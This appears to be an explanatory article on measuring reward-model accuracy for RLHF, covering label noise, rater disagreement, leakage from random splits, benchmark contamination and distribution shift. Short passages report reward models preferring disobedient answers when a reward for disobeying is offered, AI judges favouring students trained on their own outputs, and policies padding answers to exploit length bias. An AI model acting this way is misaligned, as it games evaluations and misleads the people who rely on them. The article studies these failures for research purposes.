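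A different kind of noise also did little harm. Afsharrad and colleagues replaced 25% of their training labels with random levels on the seven-level scale, which reverses the direction of roughly one label in nine. They report that the resulting reward model performed as well on benchmarks as one trained on clean labels, and that models still learned something useful with half the labels replaced.

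These experiments swapped only training labels, but careless raters make errors in both training and test labels. A reward model trained on swapped labels might still agree with the clean test labels 67% of the time. If 30% of the test labels were swapped too, its measured agreement would be 57%. The developer couldn't tell from that score whether the problem was the reward model, the test labels or a batch of close pairs. A high score on clean test labels is also weak evidence that the training labels were good.

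### Mistakes and differences of values

A rater who misreads an answer and a rater who dislikes long answers can lower inter-rater agreement by the same amount. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, tried to find out which is more common. They obtained the individual labels behind two datasets, MultiPref (four raters per pair) and HelpSteer2 (three to five), and selected pairs on which raters preferred different answers, excluding those where everyone's preference was slight or a tie. The selected pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. The public version of HelpSteer2 excludes samples with high disagreement, so a reward model tested on it is scored on fewer disputed pairs than the raters labelled.

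Three of the researchers then read 50 disputed pairs from each dataset and recorded the likely causes, often more than one per pair. Length and level of detail contributed to 38% of the MultiPref disputes and 44% of those in HelpSteer2. For instance, raters disagreed over a 356-word and a 53-word answer to whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. Unclear prompts contributed to about a fifth of the disputes, and formatting to 20% and 32%. Errors in the answers, which some raters may have missed or weighed differently, contributed to 14% and 24%. Most of the disputes looked like differences of taste, though the exact shares are uncertain because the researchers had to infer motives from the text and agreed only moderately with each other about the causes.

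In the summarisation project, by contrast, much of the disagreement apparently came from oversights or loose criteria that discussion could fix. Stiennon and colleagues, who shared a definition of a good summary, agreed with each other on 65% to 80% of comparisons, depending on difficulty, but on about 95% when they had discussed the comparisons first (though colleagues may also give way to each other). The share of disagreement that counts as error therefore depends on the task, since discussion can't make all of a chatbot's users want the same length of answer.

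Asking raters to judge the same pair twice would help to separate differences between raters from noise in each rater's choices. If two raters agree 73% of the time and each repeats their own earlier choice 95% of the time, most of the disagreement comes from differences between them. If they repeat their own choices only 73% of the time, it is mostly noise. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* made this comparison for tweets and found that annotators agreed with themselves more than with others in every dataset but one.

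Some labels may reflect neither a mistake nor a value, but a preference formed on the spot or no preference at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) distinguishes both cases from stable preferences. An experiment by Wu suggests that such labels are common. After participants chose between two answers, the next page sometimes presented the rejected answer as their choice and asked them to justify it. They failed to notice the swap in 91% of 200 trials. One participant, who had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, praised the accuracy of the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet. The 91% is not an error rate for labels, because people can forget which text they chose and still have had a reason for choosing it.

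Reward models trained in the usual way don't represent disagreement between raters. Zhang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2 to predict five-point ratings that had been combined across raters. The average gap it predicted between the two answers was almost as large when raters strongly disagreed (1.34 points) as when they agreed (1.57). They then trained models on every rater's label to predict a distribution of scores for each answer, which made disputed pairs easier to detect. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) continues this work with models that predict both a mean score and a spread. Held-out agreement doesn't measure whether a model can recognise disputed pairs, and testing that requires several labels per pair.

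Suppose 60% of raters prefer short answers, 40% prefer long ones, and every test pair sets a short answer against a long one. A reward model that always scores the short answer higher reaches 60% agreement, which is the ceiling. With e at 40%, the noise correction turns this into (0.60 − 0.40) / 0.20, or 100%. But the model disagrees with the same 40% of raters on every pair. Both scores would be the same if a different 40% were in the minority each time, though the model would then agree with each rater 60% of the time.

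## What does a random split let the model see in advance?

When developers split preference pairs at random, the same raters label training and test pairs, and the two sets often share prompts or conversations. A reward model can learn facts about those people and texts during training and use them to predict test labels. Researchers call this leakage. It raises held-out agreement, but the gain disappears when the model scores answers for new people or prompts.

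### Learning the rater instead of the answer

Suppose 60% of raters always prefer the longer answer and 40% always prefer the shorter one. Each rater writes their own prompts on a favourite topic, such as gardening or tax. A reward model that ignores the topic can match at most 60% of the labels, by always scoring the longer answer higher. But a reward model could learn that the gardening prompts come from someone who prefers short answers. If it can infer every rater's preference from the topic in this way, it scores 100% on a random split.

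The model is then tested on new raters, who write about the same topics but prefer the longer answer 60% of the time regardless of topic. The model still favours the longer answer on 60% of prompts and the shorter one on 40%, so it agrees with the new raters on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of pairs. "Always pick the longer" scores 60% on both the random split and the new raters. A developer who relied on the random split would therefore choose the model that does worse with new raters.

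Real cues are weaker than this. If the topic identified the rater on only a quarter of pairs, and the model judged the rest by length, it would score 58% on new raters and 70% on the random split, a score that would not look suspicious.

Leakage of this kind requires raters with stable habits, text that reveals who is rating, and enough pairs from each rater for the model to learn the connection. It is most likely where raters write their own prompts, as Anthropic's and Meta's did, because people return to the same subjects and phrasings. If customers write the prompts and the developer assigns them to raters at random, the prompt contains no information about who the rater is, but it would if the developer assigned medical prompts to nurses and coding prompts to programmers.

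### InstructGPT's test on new raters

The direct way to measure rater leakage is to test the reward model on people who labelled none of its training data. In a separate experiment, Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups with roughly equal amounts of data, trained a reward model on four groups and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each group had been held out once. Across three random seeds, the models agreed with raters from their training groups 72.4 ± 0.4% of the time and with raters from the held-out group 69.6 ± 0.9% of the time.

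Those labels follow the paper's main text. An appendix swaps them, giving 72.4% as the accuracy between groups and 69.6% as the accuracy within them. The main text is almost certainly right, because it describes the result as a small decrease for held-out raters, and there is no reason to expect a model to be more accurate on raters who were not in its training data.

The gap is 2.8 points. If the margins are independent 95% intervals, like the paper's error bars, the gap has a margin of about 1 point, so it is probably real. The rotation also makes the comparison fairer than a single split would. Each group serves as a training group four times and as the held-out group once, so a group with unusually inconsistent raters would lower both averages.

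The models scored 22.4 points above the 50% expected from guessing on familiar raters, and 19.6 points above it on new ones. About seven-eighths of the gain therefore carried over to new raters, which rules out the idea that the models mostly memorised individuals. The remaining eighth need not come from recognising individuals either. Dividing about 40 raters into groups makes each group around eight people, whose average taste will differ somewhat by chance from that of the other 32.

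However, the held-out raters closely resembled the training raters. All of them came through Upwork or Scale AI, passed the same screening test, followed the same instructions and could ask questions in the same chat room. A habit that all 40 shared would raise both figures equally, so the gap would not change. Customers also wrote about 80% of the prompts, so the prompts contained fewer clues about who was rating. The gap could well be larger in datasets whose raters write every prompt.

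Ouyang and colleagues also had their second set of raters, who had not taken the screening test, compare the finished language models. These raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the training raters did. But the training raters chose the largest InstructGPT model over GPT-3 85% of the time, so moderate differences in taste would not have changed the winner.

### When annotators write the examples themselves

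Much larger drops occur in some datasets whose annotators wrote the text. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied three such datasets using BERT, an early language model. In OpenBookQA, 84 people wrote 5,457 multiple-choice science questions, and one person wrote 24% of them. The team set aside all the questions by five of the less prolific annotators, trained BERT on the rest, and compared its accuracy on the set-aside questions with its accuracy on a random test set of the same size.

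In each of five such groups, accuracy was lower on the unseen annotators, by 12 to 23 points and by 17 on average. Each test set held only about 40 to 130 questions, so the individual figures are rough. Results on the other two datasets were mixed. On CommonsenseQA, another question-answering set, the change ranged from a drop of 9.5 points to a gain of 6.5. On MNLI, which has 380 annotators and over 400,000 examples, it ranged from a drop of 4.6 points to a gain of 2.5.

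Geva and colleagues tested whether the unseen annotators had written harder questions. They held out one prolific annotator at a time, then moved 10% to 30% of that person's questions into the training set, removing other questions to keep its size constant. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy on the annotator's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points. A few extra examples would not have helped that much if the questions were inherently hard. BERT could also identify who had written a question. For the five most prolific CommonsenseQA annotators, its F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses, where 1 is perfect) was between 0.76 and 0.91.

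This result only partly transfers to preference data. An OpenBookQA annotator wrote the wrong options as well as the question, so a habit such as making the right option the longest would give away the answer directly. A preference rater usually chooses between answers written by language models, so the rater's style can appear only in the prompt, and the reward model must connect that style with how the rater tends to choose.

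Even when annotators write the text, the drop can be small if each writes only a small share of it. *Cascading Biases* (Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar, 2022) collected 1,225 reading-comprehension questions from 73 people, who were each asked to write at most 32. In six of seven comparisons, splitting by annotator instead of at random changed accuracy by no more than a point. The choice of annotators for the training set mattered more. Models trained on questions from annotators who took shortcuts, such as copying phrases from the passage, were usually more than 3 points less accurate than models trained on questions from randomly chosen annotators.

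### When raters only label

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You Are What You Annotate*, come closer to the usual preference setting, because their raters judged texts they had not been asked to write. For each of the five datasets they collected that have more than 50 raters, the team trained BERT once on the text alone and once on the text plus a learned code for each rater. They tested both models on raters seen in training and on new ones.

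| Dataset | Text only, known raters | Text only, new raters | With rater code, known raters | With rater code, new raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 75.1% | 74.9% | 75.7% | 73.9% |
| Emotions | 63.0% | 62.9% | 70.0% | 62.0% |
| Humour | 54.3% | 54.3% | 58.2% | 53.5% |
| Inference | 40.8% | 40.8% | 44.2% | 40.3% |
| Sentiment | 47.1% | 43.9% | 60.2% | 40.8% |

In four of the five datasets, the text-only model did equally well on known and new raters. It received no information about the raters, so it lost none when they changed. On the fifth dataset, sentiment, it scored 3 points lower on new raters, but some of that drop may be because the two splits used different test examples.

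In every dataset, giving the model a code that identified the rater raised its accuracy on known raters, by as much as 13 points, and lowered it on new raters. This is the same pattern as in the gardening example, but with real raters and smaller numbers. The humour dataset is the most like preference data, because its raters read two texts and picked the funnier one or declared a tie. The code raised accuracy on known raters by 4 points there.

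### New users in personalised reward models

Some recent reward models deliberately use the rater's identity to learn each user's preferences. Research on them routinely separates known from new users, but the model usually has some data on the "new" users too. *LoRe* (2025) reports "seen accuracy" on new pairs from users in the training data and "unseen accuracy" on users outside it, after each new user has supplied a few labels. *CoPL* (2025) does the same with 100 new users, who each label 8 or 16 pairs before the model is tested on 50 pairs from them. These tests measure how quickly a model adapts to a new user, whereas a rater-disjoint split measures how well it predicts the preferences of someone it has no data on, as an ordinary reward model with one score for everybody has to do.

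In one experiment, *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) uses publicly available reward models instead of people as raters, and holds some of them out as new users. A reward model always gives the same pair the same label, so its preferences are easier to learn than those of human raters, who sometimes contradict themselves.

*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) includes a control that would also help with rater leakage. It predicts a user's held-out choices with a scoring rule fitted to that user, then with one fitted to another user picked at random. The difference in accuracy is how much of the first rule's accuracy depends on the person. If a developer ran this comparison on an ordinary rater pool and found almost no difference, rater leakage would not be a concern, because a model could gain little accuracy from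 learning individual raters' tastes.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) indicates how large the personal part can be. Its test pairs depend on each user's stated needs. Reward models given no information about the user still score 70% to 75%, because many personal criteria, such as a clear structure, are common to most people. A model given the user's actual criteria scores 98% to 99%, a gain of up to 29 percentage points. The gain would probably be smaller on general chat data, because this benchmark focuses on personal needs.

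### When the rater is a language model

A developer who has one language model label every pair can't create a rater-disjoint split, because the training and held-out pairs will always have the same rater.

This is common in public data. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes about 82,000 pairs that produced the top model on RewardBench, a widely used benchmark for reward models. One earlier reward model, ArmoRM, labelled 73% of the pairs, GPT-4 labelled 10%, and people labelled 17%. When the team later retrained their models, they used a validation set of pairs that ArmoRM had labelled to decide when to stop training.

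An AI rater is usually more consistent than a pool of people, so its labels are easier to predict. For example, a judge model might agree with human raters on 65% of pairs, and a reward model might match the judge's choice on 90% of held-out pairs. If the reward model's disagreements with the judge are unrelated to the judge's own errors, the reward model agrees with people on 0.90 × 0.65 + 0.10 × 0.35 = 62% of pairs, but the developer sees only the 90% agreement with the judge.

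The test also counts the judge's biases as correct. Liu and colleagues noticed that ArmoRM often scored answers from a small Llama model higher than answers from much larger models, and they attributed this to a bias in ArmoRM. They adjusted the scores when choosing which pairs to keep, but ArmoRM still determined which answer in each pair was labeled better. If a bias affected those labels, a reward model that learned it would have higher held-out agreement.

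Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured how much AI judges favor models trained on their own answers. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and fine-tuned a separate copy of a smaller "student" model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against each other on two public benchmarks. The leakage score is the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. If each judge gives its own student a 60% win rate and the other judge gives that student 40%, the average is 50% and the score is 20%.

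With Mistral 7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. With a larger student, Qwen 2.5 14B, the scores were 27.9%, 21.9% and 1.7%. A score near zero means that the two judges reported nearly the same win rates, so GPT-4o and Llama apparently favored similar responses in these comparisons. Training on one AI's labels and testing on another's might therefore provide little independent check, even when the two AIs come from different companies, as GPT-4o and Llama do.

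Switching to another version of the same AI lowers the score more, but not to zero. The score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro replaced the original judges, and to 2.8% with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro.

The students in these experiments imitated answers that the judges wrote, but the more relevant case for preference data is a judge that only picks the better of two answers. When Li and colleagues trained students with DPO on each judge's choices, the score was 5.2%. This suggests that labels pass on much less of a judge's taste than full answers do. None of these figures converts into points of held-out agreement, because they measure win rates of trained language models, not the accuracy of a reward model.

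Style seems to carry much of the effect. The judges could not recognise their own students' answers any better than chance, but a small classifier trained for the purpose identified which of three students had written an answer 82% of the time. When the team had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. (The starting figure is lower than before because the judges had to change when Gemini 1.5 was withdrawn.)

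The bias also appears when GPT-4's verdicts are compared with human labels. Li and colleagues collected human-labelled pairs in which one answer came from a model trained on GPT-4's output, such as Vicuna. GPT-4's rate of wrongly preferring that model's answer was 17.8 points higher than its rate of wrongly rejecting it. A test set labelled by GPT-4 would hide such errors because it would count GPT-4's verdicts as correct.

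### Pairs that share a prompt or a ranking

Test labels can also leak into the training set when raters label the same text. In the simplest case, the same pair appears in both sets. If 10% of test pairs are duplicates of this kind, and the reward model gets 95% of those right and 70% of the others, it scores 72.5% overall. That is 2.5 points higher than its accuracy on the other pairs, a difference about as large as the gap between old and new raters in the InstructGPT experiment.

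A random split can also leak test answers if it puts comparisons from the same conversation in both the training and test sets. In conversations like those in Anthropic's data, a training prompt can then contain the reply that won an earlier comparison in the test set. The reward model could learn to favour text it has already seen, which would help only on such a split.

Rankings cause the worst overlap. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, and if a developer randomly puts 10% of them in the test set, the training pairs often imply the test labels. When the training set shows that A beat C and C beat B, A must have beaten B. Such a chain exists for about three-quarters of the test pairs. A model that memorised the training pairs and guessed on the remaining quarter would score about 87%, even if it had learned nothing that applied to another prompt. Splitting by prompt prevents this,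 as does Ouyang and colleagues' split by customer.

Keeping each ranking on one side of the split doesn't make its pairs independent, however. If an answer is unusually hard to judge, the reward model may get all eight of its pairs wrong. The number of independent pairs that would give equally precise results is called the effective sample size:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

This is the same correction as for prompts from one customer, except that m is now the number of pairs from each ranking and ρ is the correlation within a ranking. With 1,000 pairs, 36 from each ranking and a correlation of 0.3, the denominator is 11.5 and the effective sample size is 87. The margin of error on a score of 70% is then 9.6 points, compared with 2.8 points for 1,000 independent pairs.

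The 1,000 pairs come from only about 28 rankings. Labelling more prompts would help much more than ranking more answers per prompt. Taking one pair from each of 1,000 prompts would require far more reading per pair, but it would restore the 2.8-point margin.

### Overlap with public benchmarks

Testing on a public benchmark avoids a random split, but the training data may still contain the benchmark's prompts. Nathan Lambert, who maintains RewardBench, found this in the Skywork data and described it in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*. With a script, he found that 673 of the benchmark's nearly 3,000 prompts shared a run of at least seven words with a Skywork prompt.

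Nobody seems to have copied the prompts deliberately. The main source was a dataset made by giving Llama 3.1 405B an empty chat template and letting it write both the user's request and the reply. Lambert suspects Meta had trained Llama on some of them, which the model then reproduced. Of the 673 matches, 233 were maths problems and 297 were coding tasks, with around 50 in each of six programming languages.

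Other public collections overlap too. Liu and colleagues ran the same script on several of them.

| Training data | RewardBench prompts with a match | Matching prompts in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 800 | 15,349 |
| Skywork 80K, first version | 673 | 5,402 |
| Skywork 80K, cleaned version | 460 | 445 |
| Nectar | 381 | 2,394 |

Liu and colleagues removed the matching prompts from the main source and retrained both of their reward models. The RewardBench scores rose instead of falling, from 92.5% to 93.1% for the smaller model and from 93.8% to 94.3% for the larger. Removing every remaining match made almost no further difference.

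A later benchmark supports the view that the overlap had little effect on scores. Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 mostly from unpublished prompts and checked them for overlap with twenty common language-model tests. The larger Skywork model scored 75.8% on RewardBench 2 when trained on the original data and 75.3% when trained on the cleaned data. If the first version's RewardBench score had come from memorised prompts, that version should have done clearly worse than the second on new prompts.

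The likely reason is that only the prompts overlapped. Llama wrote new answers and ArmoRM labelled them, so the training data didn't reveal which of the benchmark's own answers was correct. Overlap that includes the answers and their labels would be far more harmful.

Both Skywork models scored about 18 or 19 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original, but this isn't good evidence of leakage either. The new benchmark uses sets of four answers, in which a model has to score the right answer above three wrong ones. If a model beats each wrong answer 93.8% of the time, and the comparisons are independent, it beats all three only 82.5% of the time. This change in format alone would account for 11 of the 18 points the larger model lost, and Malik and colleagues also chose harder material.

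Searching for shared runs of words misses other forms of overlap, such as a paraphrased prompt or a multiple-choice question with its options reordered. Zhilin Wang (2025), in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, tried a different check on a later Skywork model whose training data is not public. Prompts in one part of JudgeBench, another reward-model benchmark, include an instruction to end the answer by repeating the chosen letter five times, as in "KKKKK". Wang deleted that instruction and the repeated letters. Deleting them should not affect which answer is correct.

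The newest Skywork model fell from 80.5% to 66.9%, while four related models fell by 4.6 to 5.9 points. It had led the most similar model, which had the same base model but less training data, by almost 6 points before the change, and trailed it by 3 points afterwards. The test has only 154 items, so the newest model's drop is 21 items, compared with seven to nine for the others. This larger drop suggests that the model had learned the benchmark's format, but it can't show whether the benchmark's questions were in the training data.

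## What happens to accuracy when prompts or answers change?

A test set without leakage gives an honest estimate of accuracy on its own mixture of data, but developers rarely use a reward model on exactly that mixture. In the simplest case only the proportions change, say from mostly chat to mostly code. A developer who knows the accuracy in each category can then calculate the new overall figure:

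accuracy in use = sum over categories of (share in use × accuracy in that category)

The prediction is less precise than the original score. Suppose a reward model agrees with raters on 80% of 900 chat pairs and 55% of 100 coding pairs, or 77.5% overall. If 60% of the prompts in use are about code, the formula gives 65%. The margin of error is 2.6 points for the original score but 5.9 points for the prediction, which depends mostly on only 100 coding pairs. Labelling 300 more coding pairs would reduce that margin to 3.1 points.

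Reweighting assumes that accuracy within each category stays the same. It gives the wrong answer if users' coding prompts are harder than those in the test set, or if a new policy writes code in a style the raters never judged. It also can't account for categories missing from the test set. The only way to find out how far accuracy falls in these cases is to change the data and measure again.

### Changing prompts and answers separately

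LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, tested one public reward model on the Reddit summaries collected by Stiennon and colleagues. They machine-translated the posts (the prompts), the summaries (the answers) or both into French, Spanish and German. They always translated both summaries in a pair, so the better one should have stayed better.

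| Posts | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the posts lowered accuracy by 2 points, and translating the summaries lowered it by 6.6, about 30% of the model's advantage over guessing. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence in its choices and how often they are right. It rose by more than 5 points when the summaries changed but fell slightly when only the posts did. Part of the drop in accuracy may come from the translation software, which could have blurred differences in style that the raters had noticed.

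In a second experiment, the team randomly inserted, deleted or replaced words, gradually raising the probability of a change. Accuracy again fell faster when they damaged the summaries than when they damaged the posts. Calibration was worst with light damage to the summaries, because accuracy dropped before confidence did. With heavy damage, confidence dropped too, and calibration became better than on the original text.

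Accuracy fell less than the team expected, even when the posts were random words. Nobody can tell whether a summary is faithful without seeing the post, so the model must have based many of its choices on the summary alone, perhaps on how fluent it was. A small drop in accuracy when prompts change can therefore mean that the reward model makes little use of the prompt. Such a model would give high scores to fluent answers to the wrong question.

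LeVine and colleagues also tried to detect the changed data from the two scores alone, using a formula that flags a pair if both scores are low. Given one pair with translated summaries and one original pair, the formula ranked the translated pair as more unusual 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With translated posts, the figure was 63%. A developer could use this as a rough warning, but it would miss many changed pairs or raise many false alarms.

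Training a policy changes the answers but not the prompts, so the larger loss in accuracy, from changed answers, is more relevant to RLHF. The drop in accuracy that Stiennon and colleagues saw on their PPO policy's summaries fits this pattern, although raters also found those pairs harder to judge.

### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Public preference datasets differ in their prompts, answers and raters all at once. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained reward models on one dataset and tested them on several others. The table shows their results for reward models based on Gemma 2B, a small Google model. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, Anthropic's raters labelled HH-RLHF, and visitors to a chatbot comparison website labelled Arena.

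| Trained on | Tested on UltraFeedback | Tested on HH-RLHF | Tested on Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 77.7% | 58.0% | 74.4% |
| HH-RLHF | 63.9% | 70.4% | 67.4% |
| Arena | 66.2% | 54.2% | 74.1% |

The model trained on UltraFeedback reached 58.0% on HH-RLHF, compared with 70.4% for the model trained on HH-RLHF itself, so the change of data accounts for a loss of about 12 points. The UltraFeedback model's full drop from its accuracy on UltraFeedback was 20 points, but part of that drop is due to HH-RLHF's labels being harder to predict for any model of this kind. On Arena, the UltraFeedback model did as well as the model trained on Arena, probably because UltraFeedback has about 15 times as many pairs.

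Comparing scores within a column in this way separates the accuracy lost to a shift from the difficulty of the new labels. A developer who compares only the held-out score with the score on new data mixes the two, and may blame the reward model for a drop in accuracy that comes from raters disagreeing more.

The main aim of Lin and colleagues was to compare ordinary reward models, which they call explicit, with the scores implied by DPO. Because DPO makes the answers that raters chose more probable, the trained policy can also serve as a reward model:

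implicit score = β × ln(probability of the answer under the trained policy / its probability under the starting policy)

Explicit and implicit reward models were trained on each of the three datasets with three base models, which gives nine comparisons. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, average accuracy was 76.6% for explicit models and 76.7% for implicit ones. On the other datasets, explicit models averaged 66.3% and implicit ones 63.5%, and the implicit model was less accurate in all nine comparisons. With the larger Gemma 7B trained on HH-RLHF, the implicit model was 3.6 points ahead on held-out pairs but 2 points behind on the other datasets, so a developer choosing by held-out agreement would have picked the model that was less accurate on those datasets.

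The team also changed one thing at a time. In one test, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but had versions of Llama 3 write new answers. In another, they took models trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news articles. The explicit reward models did better in both tests.

### Why a paraphrase can reverse a score

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) traced the difference to how each type of model computes its score. An explicit model first turns the whole answer into a list of numbers, called a hidden representation, and calculates the score from that. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, so training on one answer also changes the scores of its paraphrases. An implicit model instead adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the answer. Training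 it to favour "yes" may leave the score of "certainly" unchanged, or even lower it.

The team proved this for a simplified case in which every answer is one token long and training changes only the model's last layer. Each token has its own row of weights in that layer. A training pair changes only the rows for its two answers, so tokens that never appear as training answers keep their starting weights. The difference in score between two such tokens stays at zero, and the implicit model's accuracy on them is exactly 50%, however long training lasts. An explicit model can still rank them correctly if their hidden representations resemble those of the training answers.

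Accuracy can fall below 50% on longer answers. In one experiment, explicit and implicit reward models were trained on statements followed by a few stock phrases of agreement (chosen) or disagreement (rejected). Both types ranked every original phrase correctly, including on new statements. When the phrases were replaced with paraphrases, the explicit models still ranked all of them correctly, but the implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly.

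They then trained six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters as both types, first on UltraFeedback and then on a mathematics dataset. For the chat models, the rewording test used UltraFeedback answers that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated, and the new subjects were maths and code. For the maths models, the rewording test was a second maths dataset with solutions in a different style, and the new subjects were chat and code.

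| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Held-out pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Reworded answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | New subjects | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | Held-out pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Reworded answers | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | New subjects | 50.5% | 51.7% |

A high held-out score can be a poor guide to accuracy on other data. Both types of maths model scored 97% on held-out pairs, but on the second maths dataset one was almost perfect and the other was close to guessing. On chat and code, both were close to guessing. Explicit models were not always better, and the best model for one kind of change was the worst for another. In the chat results, the implicit models were about 10 points worse than the explicit ones on held-out pairs but about 10 points better on new subjects.

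### Rewriting the test without changing the right answer

In the maths pairs that Razin and colleagues took from RewardBench, the format gives away which solution is correct, so some of those scores may be misleading. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, found that the correct solution always puts its final answer in a box and the wrong one always puts it under an "Answer" heading. When they swapped the two formats, a reward model's accuracy could fall from above 95% to 73%.

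This was one of 28 changes that they applied to RewardBench's pairs, all designed to preserve which answer was better. Some are ordinary, such as paraphrasing the text, adding typing errors, or converting the text to speech and back. Others are deliberately awkward, such as adding the comment "bad" after each line of the correct program and "good" after each line of the wrong one. The team tested ten of the highest-scoring reward models on RewardBench. Models of all types and sizes lost accuracy, and many scored below 50% under the more adversarial changes.

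The awkward changes matter less to a developer whose users will never send such text. The team's breakdown for a reward model it trained itself is more useful to that developer. Averaged over all the changes, the model's accuracy on chat pairs fell from 93.6% to 78.3%, but paraphrasing alone lowered it by only 5 points. In the other three categories, paraphrasing lowered accuracy by between 5 and 12 points. Even a 5-point drop is larger than many of the gaps between neighbouring models in a ranking.

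Wu and colleagues then trained a second model with an extra penalty for giving a text and its paraphrase different scores. On the original pairs, this model was 2 to 6 points less accurate in every category, so it would rank below the first model on the unchanged benchmark. On the changed pairs, it was 3 to 4 points more accurate in three of the four categories, including on changes it had not been trained on, but 2 points less accurate on safety pairs. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) has since applied the same set of changes to reward models based on Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5, to compare training methods meant to make them less sensitive to such changes.

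### Large changes of subject that did little harm

A change that looks drastic can have little effect on accuracy. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) built 69 pairs of training and test sets. They trained each reward model on one kind of instruction and tested it on another. Some of the shifts were extreme, such as from cooking to mathematics, easy puzzles to hard ones, or English to Spanish.

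Reward models based on LLaMA 30B handled many of these changes well. A model trained on Python programming tasks was right on 84% of US history questions, which was 87% of the accuracy the team could get by training on history directly. A model trained on normal Python did almost as well on an altered version of the language as one trained on that version.

The scores were high partly because the pairs were easier to judge than most preference data. For many pairs, the team had ChatGPT write a bad answer to set against a good one. A student who checked samples from seven datasets agreed with 94% of the labels, and raters rarely agree that often about two answers from the same chatbot. The results show that what a reward model learns about bad answers can carry over to a distant subject, but they don't show that it could rank two decent history essays.

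The models did much worse on the other shifts, which tested for specific mistakes. In one, a reward model trained on ordinary instructions judged answers to instructions that offered a reward for disobeying. A simplified instruction of this kind asks for an animal that barks and forbids capital letters, but adds that an answer in capitals would earn $100. The models often preferred the disobedient answer. They also preferred accurate answers when the instruction asked for inaccurate ones, and they favoured common human misconceptions.

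Clymer and colleagues looked for a common cause and found that the reward models tended to score text higher when it had low perplexity, meaning that the original language model could predict it easily. The reward models' choices matched a rule that always picks the more predictable answer on 70% of the test pairs, but matched the correct labels on only 66%. In this sense, the models had learned to recognise plausible text slightly better than obedience. This also helps to explain the good results on extreme shifts, because a correct answer about history is usually more predictable than a wrong one.

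It is less clear why the reward models had this preference. If they had learned it from their training pairs, it should have been strongest where predictability was the best guide to the training labels. The team found only a weak correlation of this kind (0.2). They suggest instead that features common in ordinary text are easier for a reward model to learn, but call their evidence for this weak.

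Larger models were more accurate on the extreme shifts but not, on average, on the shifts that tested for specific mistakes. Results for small models still predicted those for large ones. Across all 69 shifts, the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy had a correlation of 0.95 with the 30-billion-parameter model's, so a developer could look for weaknesses with less compute by testing a smaller model. But the largest model was at most ten times the size of the smallest, and the pattern may not hold over a wider range.

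The team also compared training methods on 15 of the hardest shifts. When training and test data matched, LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights, had the highest accuracy at 94%. A method that looks for a direction in the model's internal activations reached 86%. When the data changed, the second method improved on the rule of picking the more predictable answer by three times as much as LoRA did. This comparison is unfair to LoRA, because the team chose these 15 shifts partly because they were hard for standard fine-tuning. The two methods tied on the full set of extreme shifts.

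Together with the rewriting experiments, these results suggest that how different two datasets look is a poor predictor of how much accuracy reward models lose between them. Moving from Python to history preserved most of the features that distinguish good answers from bad ones. Replacing a box with a heading barely changed the text, but it broke a correlation that some models had relied on.

### Many models fit the same data

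Several rules can often fit the training data equally well but may give different answers elsewhere, which researchers call underspecification. Suppose one reward model always prefers the more accurate answer and another always prefers the longer one. In 90% of the held-out pairs, the more accurate answer is also longer, and raters pick it 75% of the time. In the other 10%, the more accurate answer is shorter, and raters pick it 60% of the time.

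The first model then agrees with raters on 0.9 × 75 + 0.1 × 60 = 73.5% of pairs, and the second on 0.9 × 75 + 0.1 × 40 = 71.5%. Even when both models score the same 1,000 pairs, the margin of error on this 2-point difference is also 2 points, so the developer could easily choose either model.

Suppose a policy learns to pad its answers, so that the longer answer is the less accurate one in 60% of pairs. If raters choose as before, the first model's accuracy falls to 66% and the second's to 54%. The gap between them grows from 2 points to 12, and training a policy on the second model would strongly reward further padding.

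### Twenty-five reward models with nearly equal scores

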